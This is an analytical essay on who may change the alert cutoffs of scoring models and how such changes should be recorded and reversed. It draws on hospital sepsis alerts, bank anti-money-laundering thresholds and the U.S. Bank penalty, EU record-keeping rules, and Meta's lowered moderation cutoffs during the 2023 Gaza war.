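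The AEGIS software from Afdideh and colleagues also checks new versions against a fixed reference. In a simulation with hospital sepsis data, one version's sensitivity fell to 70.2%, which was above the minimum but 2.1 points below the reference, so the software sent it to clinicians for review. The software's rules were less responsive to a rise in false alarms. It approved two consecutive versions with specificities of 95.6% and 85.6%, whose AUCs were nearly the same. At a base rate of 2%, the second would produce about 1,410 false flags per 10,000 cases, compared with about 430 for the first. Afdideh and colleagues describe their limits as illustrative, and a hospital would need to add a limit for its workload.

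The safeguards tested by Feng and colleagues are also weaker when conditions change, which matters to anyone who retunes for that reason. In most of their simulations, the patient population stayed constant. When they let the ranking of the versions change over time, bad versions could look better when tested. In these simulations, sensitivity under the rule in the last row of the table averaged 68.7% over the whole run, compared with 71.2% for a model that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that can control errors when the data shift.

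### The cost of waiting for approval

Leaving the model unchanged also has a downside, and in some of these simulations it was larger. When each proposed version was four points better than the last, the strict rule gave an average sensitivity of about 75% over the whole period, compared with 79% for approving every change and 68% for never updating.

For the hospital with the outbreak, timing is a bigger problem. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days of review time, so a six-week outbreak could be over before the vendor had an answer. The first Aberdeen resets and the London reset by Kelly and colleagues don't show how quickly approval could come in routine care, because none of them affected anyone's treatment.

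Comparing sensitivity before and after the change could also lead a regulator to the wrong decision. The higher cutoff lowers sensitivity, but nurses can review only 650 of the 950 weekly alerts at the lower cutoff. If they took those alerts in order of arrival, as in the capped service earlier, they would reach about 328 patients with sepsis a week, compared with 419 at the higher cutoff. If the hospital waited six weeks for permission, nurses would miss about 550 more patients than if it had raised the cutoff at once.

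This calculation holds only if the nurses cannot sort alerts by score. If they can, they will review the same 650 patients whether or not the vendor moves the cutoff, so waiting for approval does no harm. If the hospital can bring in more nurses, raising the cutoff does harm, because it removes alerts that somebody could have answered. A regulator judging the request would need to know how the ward handles its alerts as well as how the model performs.

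A planned range seems to me the best answer for most foreseeable changes, because the slow review happens before the outbreak and the vendor or hospital can then act within days. The reviewers can set a minimum sensitivity and require the vendor to compare each new cutoff with the original one, which prevents a series of small moves from adding up. But the range has to be wide enough to be useful. The example plan stopped at 1.81, where the hospital would still have about 130 more alerts a week than its nurses could review.

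## Who may authorize a change: bank supervision

American bank supervisors generally leave the cutoff for money-laundering alerts to the bank, expect people who didn't build the model to check it, and examine the results later. A medical-device vendor, by contrast, may need a regulator's consent to move a cutoff.

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that was the main US text on this subject for fifteen years. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew three other documents the same day, including a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

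SR 26-2 isn't binding. A bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, but the agencies can act if poor management of a model leads to an unsafe practice or a violation of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* concludes that the main parts of the old framework remain, with more emphasis on matching effort to a model's importance.

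### Builders, users and validators

Under this framework, developers build and test a model. Users, such as the staff who review its alerts, contribute their knowledge of the business and question unexpected results. Validators check whether the model works as intended, normally before its first use and again later. Internal auditors check that the whole process is rigorous, without repeating the validation.

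The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that can lead to changes in a model. The critics need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the bank to get those changes made.

After launch, the bank should monitor whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's customers, products or markets change. It should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the results stay outside limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The agencies don't prescribe those limits or how often to check them.

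The guidance also doesn't specify who may change an alert cutoff. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A bank could argue that moving a cutoff doesn't change the model, because the score is the estimate and the cutoff is a decision about how to use it. The definition also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, so the guidance might not cover a rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain sum, though it would cover a score for unusual behaviour.

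The withdrawn 2021 statement was more specific, and Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* quotes its passage on periodically testing thresholds to make sure they are still effective. Examiners can still ask about cutoffs under a separate manual. The FFIEC, a council of federal regulators, instructs them in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* to determine whether a bank's filtering criteria are reasonable and whether someone independent has verified the programming.

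A bank can fairly easily put a new cutoff through this chain. The unit that reviews alerts proposes the change, the developers estimate how many alerts and missed cases it would produce, and a validator checks the evidence. The validator should not report to whoever pays for the reviewers, because a higher cutoff saves that person money.

Validation doesn't have to delay an urgent change. The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring. The same approach would suit a cutoff that has to change within days.

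A bank is still responsible for these tasks when it buys a model from a vendor. The agencies recognize that the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they expect the bank to understand the model's design and development data, validate the model, and compare its outputs with outcomes. If the bank has the model customized, it should document and justify the adjustments. A local cutoff on a vendor's score would probably count as an adjustment.

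### Testing above and below the line

A bank can test its cutoff by having investigators review a sample of accounts just above it and a sample of those just below it, which nobody would normally review. The cutoff is too high if many accounts in the lower sample are worth reporting, and it may be too low if hardly any in the upper sample are.

Suppose a bank, like the imaginary service, scores 10,000 accounts a month, of which 200 are worth reporting, and uses a cutoff of 1.64. The bank has decided that a group of accounts deserves review if at least 5% are reportable. It samples 100 accounts that score up to 0.2 above the cutoff and 100 up to 0.2 below it. The table shows the expected results at the usual base rate and after it falls.

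| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable, of 100 just above | 7 | 2 |
| Reportable, of 100 just below | 4 | 1 |
| Share of all reportable accounts that the cutoff misses | 20% | 20% |

At the usual base rate, the bank keeps the cutoff where it is because only the upper sample passes the 5% test. If eight accounts in the lower sample had been reportable, the bank would have lowered the cutoff by 0.2 and sampled the next band down, continuing until a band failed the test.

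After the base rate falls, even the upper sample fails, so the bank raises the cutoff one band at a time and stops at 2.24. This reduces its alerts from 538 a month to about 153, which is consistent with its 5% rule as long as the base rate stays low. But if the base rate returns to 2%, the new cutoff misses 81 reportable accounts a month, compared with 40 at the old one. A bank that tests every six months could miss about 245 additional accounts before it noticed the increase.

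The lower sample could also mislead a manager who doesn't move the cutoff. If the number of reportable accounts in it drops from four to one, the manager may think the system now catches nearly everything, when it still misses one reportable account in five.

These counts may also fall without any decline in laundering. Suppose 150 of the 200 reportable customers learn to split their payments, and their scores drop far below both samples. The test gives the same results as before, two and one, so the bank raises its cutoff while three quarters of the suspicious accounts go unexamined. The bank could guard against this by adding a random sample of all accounts below the cutoff. In a sample of 200, investigators would expect about three reportable accounts if customers had changed their behaviour, and probably none if laundering had declined.

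Small samples are also a problem. If four out of 100 accounts are reportable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, so one test can't reliably show whether the band's rate is above or below 5%.

### New York's Part 504

New York wrote some of this into law in Part 504, its Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, which took effect in January 2017. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) notes that federal law had never specified monitoring programmes in such detail.

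An institution must base its monitoring on an assessment of its own risks and design its thresholds to detect potential laundering. It must also document its current thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep analysing whether they are still relevant (Recor, 2021, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*). For example, a bank that had recorded that its cutoff assumes a base rate of 2% would at least know to check whether that rate still holds. Part 504 also requires testing before and after a monitoring programme goes live, and policies to ensure that the institution controls, reports and audits any changes.

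Under Part 504, the board or a senior officer must submit a finding every April that the whole programme complies, and the institution must keep the supporting records for five years. Part 504 doesn't set a timetable for reviewing thresholds or specify who must approve a new one.

The New York Department of Financial Services' draft rule would have prohibited institutions from changing a monitoring programme because they lacked the resources to review its alerts. That would have directly banned raising a cutoff to suit staffing. The department removed the ban from the final rule and instead required institutions to document any area that needs material improvement and their plans to fix it.

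The final rule still requires institutions to fund a compliant programme, so removing the ban didn't make understaffing acceptable. But an institution that raises its cutoff during a staff shortage can now argue that the new cutoff also reflects its risks. The ban, however, could have made it hard for a bank to remove a wasteful alert without seeming to save on staff. CRISIL points out that the rule doesn't apply to national banks such as U.S. Bank.

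### U.S. Bank's validator

For years, U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its investigators could handle. The bank had both testing and a form of validation, but neither led it to correct the problem, because the chief compliance officer knew that the limits caused missed reports and chose to keep them to save on staff.

In 2008, OCC examiners found that nobody had validated the bank's SearchSpace software. In 2010, they found that the person who had since validated it wasn't independent, because his main job concerned the software. The bank then had the software's manager write the validations and ask a colleague to sign them. According to FinCEN, the manager assured the colleague that by signing he wasn't claiming to validate anything. The manager expected regulators to eventually demand outside auditors, which would cost the bank, which had more than $340 billion in assets, at least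 "tens of thousands".

The OCC also warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. But examiners depended partly on what the bank told them, and the chief compliance officer had instructed staff not to volunteer information. In 2013, he removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The bank did not seriously try to correct the problem until June 2014, after questions from the OCC led the chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

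The bank then hired a consultant to measure what the caps had excluded, and the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) gives the results. The consultant reviewed 68 accounts that the bank's rule-based searches had flagged but that fell below the caps, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them. The same was true of 21 of 97 alerts from the transaction scores. These samples are small, but chance can't explain the first result, because even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 28%.

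The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept its monthly limit on score alerts at 1,000 instead of cutting it to 500. If the lower limit applied throughout, that is about one report for every 29 extra alerts. The samples had a much higher yield, perhaps because they came from accounts closer to the cutoff or because the consultant counted "potentially productive" accounts in them as well as those that would have led to a report. A bank that tests only the accounts next to its cutoff may therefore overestimate how many reports a large increase in alerts would produce.

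In 2018, FinCEN set its penalty against the bank at $185 million. The penalty also covered failures unrelated to the caps, such as inaccurate reports of cash transactions. FinCEN took into account that it had already told the industry it considered staff-based caps reckless. The OCC imposed a separate $75 million penalty.

Compliance Services Group describes a FinCEN case against another bank, where analysts were reviewing an average of 100 alerts a day. The compliance officer reduced the number they reviewed without enough risk-based justification. The bank agreed that it had willfully failed to file reports.

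### Stronger duties than in hospitals, and their cost

Banks must by law report activity they have reason to suspect and arrange independent testing of their programmes. A bank can therefore face penalties for keeping a cutoff that its own tests have shown to be too high. This is the clearest difference from hospital practice, where the guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI is voluntary.

A hospital could use the same kind of testing without the penalties, and might find it easier than a bank does. A clinician could often see from the record whether a patient who scored just below the cutoff had developed sepsis, while a bank investigator has to judge whether a payment looks suspicious.

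Banks complain that the model guidance made it harder to keep up with criminals. The American Bankers Association (2021) argued that the guidance was hard to apply to money laundering because the risks change quickly. It asked for examples of material adjustments and for clarity about when and how often a model needs validation. If a bank treats every new cutoff as a material change, it may have to validate the model each time. In the earlier example, the base rate returned to 2% while the cutoff stayed at 2.24. Keeping that cutoff during a three-month review would leave about 120 more reportable accounts unexamined than using the old one.

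Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Federal Banking Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management Practices* (2021) describes a related concern that the guidance might discourage banks from adopting new tools. The agencies partly accepted these concerns. In its summary of the 2021 statement, the OCC (2021) recognized the benefit of quickly updating models that detect money laundering. The agencies have since withdrawn that statement, and SR 26-2 explains which models are material but not which adjustments are.

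The American Bankers Association still welcomed the new guidance. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the association's president, Rob Nichols, says the old version had created uncertainty and hurt banks' ability to innovate. Its members pay for validation and so have an interest in lighter rules, but some of the confusion was real. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

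Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the two agencies have directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. Setting the cutoff for flagging money laundering too high mostly harms people outside the bank, and saves the bank money unless somebody discovers the missed cases. Examiners may therefore pay less attention to such cutoffs, although the bank's duty to report suspicious activity hasn't changed.

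## Recording a change and ending a temporary one

People who have permission to move a cutoff may not record the change. If nobody does, people who look at the figures later can easily mistake the effect of the new cutoff for a change in the world.

Suppose the hospital with the sepsis alert raises its cutoff for the outbreak but keeps no record of the change. The outbreak starts in week 3, and managers raise the cutoff from 1.64 to 1.97 at the start of week 5. The outbreak ends after week 10, but nobody remembers to lower the cutoff.

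| Weeks | Flags each week | Cutoff in force | Base rate, if the analyst assumes 1.64 | Base rate, if the analyst knows the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 643, 668 | 1.64 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 3–4 | 957, 938 | 1.64 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5–10 | 655, 641, 662, 649, 646, 657 | 1.97 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 11–12 | 384, 371 | 1.97 | −1.6% | 2.0% |

An analyst who has only the flag counts will see an outbreak that lasted two weeks instead of eight. If the hospital also began a hand-washing campaign in week 5, an analyst comparing flags before and after it would find a 31% fall and might credit the campaign, although just as many patients had sepsis as before.

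The last two columns use the earlier confusion-matrix formula, first with the error rates for a cutoff of 1.64 and then with those for the cutoff in force. The analyst would at least see from the negative base rate in weeks 11 and 12 that something was wrong. Weeks 5 to 10 look normal, even though the service missed 181 patients a week during that period.

Stored scores would help, because the analyst could apply one cutoff to all twelve weeks, as Wong and colleagues did with a cutoff of 6 at 24 hospitals. But the scores alone wouldn't show which patients got an alert at the time, or why.

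This matters to patients too. A woman who scored 1.8 in week 6 got no alert, though she would have got one in week 4. Suppose her family asks for an explanation a year later, when the cutoff is back at 1.64. With no record of the change, the hospital finds a score above the cutoff and no alert, and concludes that the software failed. Managers had actually decided not to flag patients like her, but her family can't challenge that decision because nobody knows about it.

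### What a usable record holds

Here is a specimen entry for the hospital's change.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Sepsis alert, model version 3.2, all adult wards |
| Old and new cutoff | 1.64 to 1.97 |
| In effect from | Monday 1 February, 07:00 |
| Reason | Nurses can review 650 flags a week, and there are now about 950 |
| Data used | 20,000 cases from 18–31 January; base rate of 6% estimated from flags, as few diagnoses were confirmed |
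| Expected errors per week | 231 false flags and 181 missed cases (470 and 120 at the old cutoff) |
| Observed errors per week | Added 12 April: 226 false flags and 174 missed cases |
| Approver | Chief medical officer |
| Expires | Monday 15 March, 07:00 |
| Way back | Return to 1.64 if the model and equipment are unchanged, otherwise recalculate |

The reason should include the event that prompted the change and the target (here 650 flags a week), so that engineers can reset the cutoff if they retrain the model.

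Managers should write down the expected errors before the change takes effect. If the hospital later found 260 missed cases a week instead of the 181 it had forecast, it would know that its estimate of the base rate was wrong or that something else had changed. Without a written forecast, managers might accept any number of errors as an unavoidable result of the outbreak.

The exact time of a change matters when it reaches different places on different days. The Aberdeen researchers could match each jump in recalls to a software update only because the image files contained the version number.

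Error rates alone don't show whether the cutoff changed. Afdideh and colleagues published a careful table of eleven decisions about successive versions of a sepsis model, including the size of the training set, the error rates, a drift score and the check that settled each decision. Between the two versions mentioned earlier, sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 82.4% and specificity fell by ten points. Either lowering the cutoff or retraining that raised everybody's score would have had this effect. The table has no column for the cutoff, so a reader can't tell which happened.

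### What the law requires institutions to keep

Afdideh and colleagues say that American and European rules for medical AI leave several questions open, including how to structure an audit trail. The rules do require some records, and a few of those would show a change of cutoff.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lives, partly to help people identify risks and substantial modifications. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which details go in the log. If the log contains every case's score and whether the system flagged it, an analyst can recover the cutoff by finding the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged one. With 10,000 cases a week, the imaginary service's two scores would typically be only a few thousandths apart. An analyst couldn't recover the cutoff from a log that contains only the flags.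 Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so by the time the family in the example complained, the hospital could legally have deleted the relevant ones.

Providers must keep their technical documentation longer, for ten years after they put the system on the market. It has to describe relevant changes the provider makes during the system's life, which would probably include a new default cutoff. But if a hospital changes the cutoff using a setting, the provider didn't make that change and may never hear of it.

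FDA's guidance on change plans recommends that vendors update a device's labelling when they make a planned change. The labelling should describe the change, the device's current performance, and how users will learn of the change, for example through release notes or a version history. A vendor that moves a cutoff under its plan should therefore tell its customers. The guidance has no recommendation that hospitals keep a history of their own settings.

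Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the EU's Digital Services Act sets separate duties for online platforms. All but the smallest must publish a report at least once a year with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest must do so every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. When a platform removes a post, it must also tell the user if it used automation to decide. None of these duties requires a platform to disclose a cutoff, and a six-week change would affect less than a quarter of the period covered by a six-month report.

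| Record | Would it capture a change of cutoff alone? |
|---|---|
| AI Act logs | Only if they include scores or the cutoff |
| AI Act technical documentation | Probably, if the provider made the change |
| FDA change-plan labelling | Yes, if the vendor made the change under its plan |
| Digital Services Act reports | Only as a change in the average error rate |

New York's Part 504 more directly requires banks to document their thresholds. A hospital or platform that wants to be able to reconstruct its decisions has to record more than these rules require.

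### Meta's emergency cutoffs after 7 October 2023

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to score how likely a post is to break its rules, and automatically removes posts that score above a cutoff. Violent posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Meta lowered several of these cutoffs. The Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, listed the affected policies as graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment.

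The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, one of two December 2023 decisions, explains that the change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta prioritized safety and removed more posts than it would have at the old cutoffs. Meta was therefore less likely to miss harmful posts when human reviewers were scarce, but more likely to remove harmless ones. The decision doesn't give the old or new cutoffs or identify who chose them.

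Some figures did become public for a related set of cutoffs, which Meta used to hide comments instead of removing posts. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023), in the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, report that managers tightened the filters for the region, then again for the Palestinian territories alone. According to a December 2023 letter from US Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the newspaper found that Meta normally hid a comment if its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules, but lowered that cutoff to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

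Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports Meta's explanation that more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules. A higher base rate can justify a lower cutoff. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities before the attack and only the base rate changed. If the odds that a random comment broke the rules rose sixfold, a comment scored 40% would be as likely to break them as one scored 80% was before. For a comment scored 25%, the odds would have to rise twelvefold. Without the base rates, outsiders can't tell how much Meta was correcting for a surge and how much it was choosing to accept more mistakes.

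The scores may also have been least accurate where Meta lowered the cutoff most, because its tools had performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. Employees objected on an internal forum. An engineer warned that the change could introduce a new bias against Palestinian users, according to leaked messages in the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*.

The Al-Shifa decision concerned an Instagram video from the second week of November. It showed the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, with dead and injured people, including children. Meta's system removed the video for graphic violence without human review, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. After the Board took the case, Meta concluded that the removal was a mistake and restored the video behind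 a warning screen.

The Board wrote that the lower cutoff may have made the problem worse. It may also have made no difference, because a video with a high enough score would have exceeded the old cutoff too. The decision doesn't include the video's score, so readers can't tell whether the lower cutoff caused the removal.

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* describes the second case, in which the lower cutoffs don't seem to have caused the removal. Meta removed a Facebook video of a woman's abduction under a rule against showing the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, after adding a copy of the video to a bank used for automatic matching. But the case is good evidence of how Meta handled temporary rules. On about 20 October, Meta began to allow such videos from selected accounts if they condemned the attack or raised awareness. It extended this exception to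 everyone on 16 November and announced it on 5 December, more than six weeks after the first change.

The Board criticized this delay. It also objected that nobody outside Meta knew when the exception would end, or whether staff had improvised it or followed an existing crisis plan. The Board had previously recommended that Meta announce the duration and expiry of such exceptions, but Meta had only partly done so.

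On the cutoffs, the Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. Meta had tried to limit the harm by not counting some automatic removals as strikes against users' accounts, which the Board considered helpful but insufficient. It repeated earlier recommendations that Meta tell users when automation removes their posts, and publish how many posts it removes automatically under each policy and what share of those removals human reviewers later reverse. The Board thought this especially important when Meta had lowered the cutoffs.

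Meta's official response, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), welcomed the decision. Meta had already restored the video, and it would give no further updates on the case because, it said, the Board had made no recommendations. The Board had made no new ones, but it had repeated earlier ones, which Meta's response did not address.

Meta had not restored its old cutoffs by 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack. A year later it told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would require "much higher confidence" before removing content (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). A researcher comparing removals in 2023, 2024 and 2025 therefore has to allow for at least three changes of cutoff, one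 of which has no precise date.

Counts of removals have the same problem as the hospital's flags. Meta told Warren that in the nine days after the attack it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content. The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) notes that Meta didn't break this figure down. Human Rights Watch documented over 1,050 cases of removed or suppressed posts by Palestinians and their supporters in October and November 2023. Neither figure shows how many posts would have stayed up at the old cutoffs.

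In March 2024, a follow-up letter published by the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024) asked Meta to list every such threshold change for a particular country or territory in the past five years. The letter requested the place, dates, language, reason, new level and number of posts affected for each change. Most of these details belong in a change record, which Meta could have filled in when it made each change.

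According to the letter, Meta had also admitted internally that it wasn't using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram because the classifier didn't work well enough. Lowering a cutoff has no effect on comments that no classifier is scoring, so a record should include which models were running as well as their cutoffs.

### Automatic expiry

Emergency measures are easy to forget. In 2020, the digital rights group EFF warned that moderation rules from a crisis "often persist when the crisis is over", and it now argues that the automation that platforms adopted during the pandemic has become permanent. The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, after which the old cutoff returns unless somebody renews the new one.

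The law rarely requires this for cutoffs. The Digital Services Act provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which should limit emergency measures to the time strictly necessary and include a public report on how long the measures lasted. A platform that hasn't joined a protocol has no such time limit.

The old cutoff may be wrong by the time it returns. If the hospital's outbreak is still under way when the cutoff drops back to 1.64, nurses who take flags in order of arrival will miss about 91 more patients with sepsis each week than they would at 1.97. If the outbreak is over and the cutoff stays at 1.97, the service misses only about 20 more patients a week than it would at 1.64.

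By that comparison, returning to the old cutoff too early does more harm per week than returning too late. But nurses would notice 300 additional flags within days, and someone could renew the higher cutoff. Nobody is likely to complain about too few flags, and if the higher cutoff stays in place for a year, the service misses more than 1,000 additional patients. The case for automatic expiry is strong here because the mistake it can cause is much easier to notice than the one it prevents. The case is weaker for a cutoff that someone has lowered, as at Meta, because forgetting to reverse the change produces too many flags, while returning to the old cutoff too early may produce too few. Wrongly removed posts do at least lead to appeals, which can reveal the problem if they reach a person.

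The objection is more serious when the scores themselves have changed, as they did in Aberdeen after the software updates to the X-ray machines. If a temporary cutoff had expired after an update, the system would have gone back to the old cutoff, which no longer meant the same thing, and recalled far too many women.

The hospital can reduce this risk by checking a few conditions before restoring the old cutoff. The model version and equipment should be the same as when staff last used that cutoff, and the number of recent flags should be consistent with the base rate the cutoff was meant for. At a cutoff of 1.97, about 380 flags a week would suggest the base rate is back to 2%, while 650 would suggest the outbreak is continuing. If a check fails, the system could keep the temporary cutoff for one more week and alert the person who approved it.

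That extension also needs a limit, or the temporary cutoff could continue indefinitely. A reminder a week before the expiry date would give staff time to collect confirmed outcomes and calculate a new cutoff if neither of the existing ones fits. Each renewal should have its own entry in the record, with a new reason and error forecast, since the original forecast may no longer apply.
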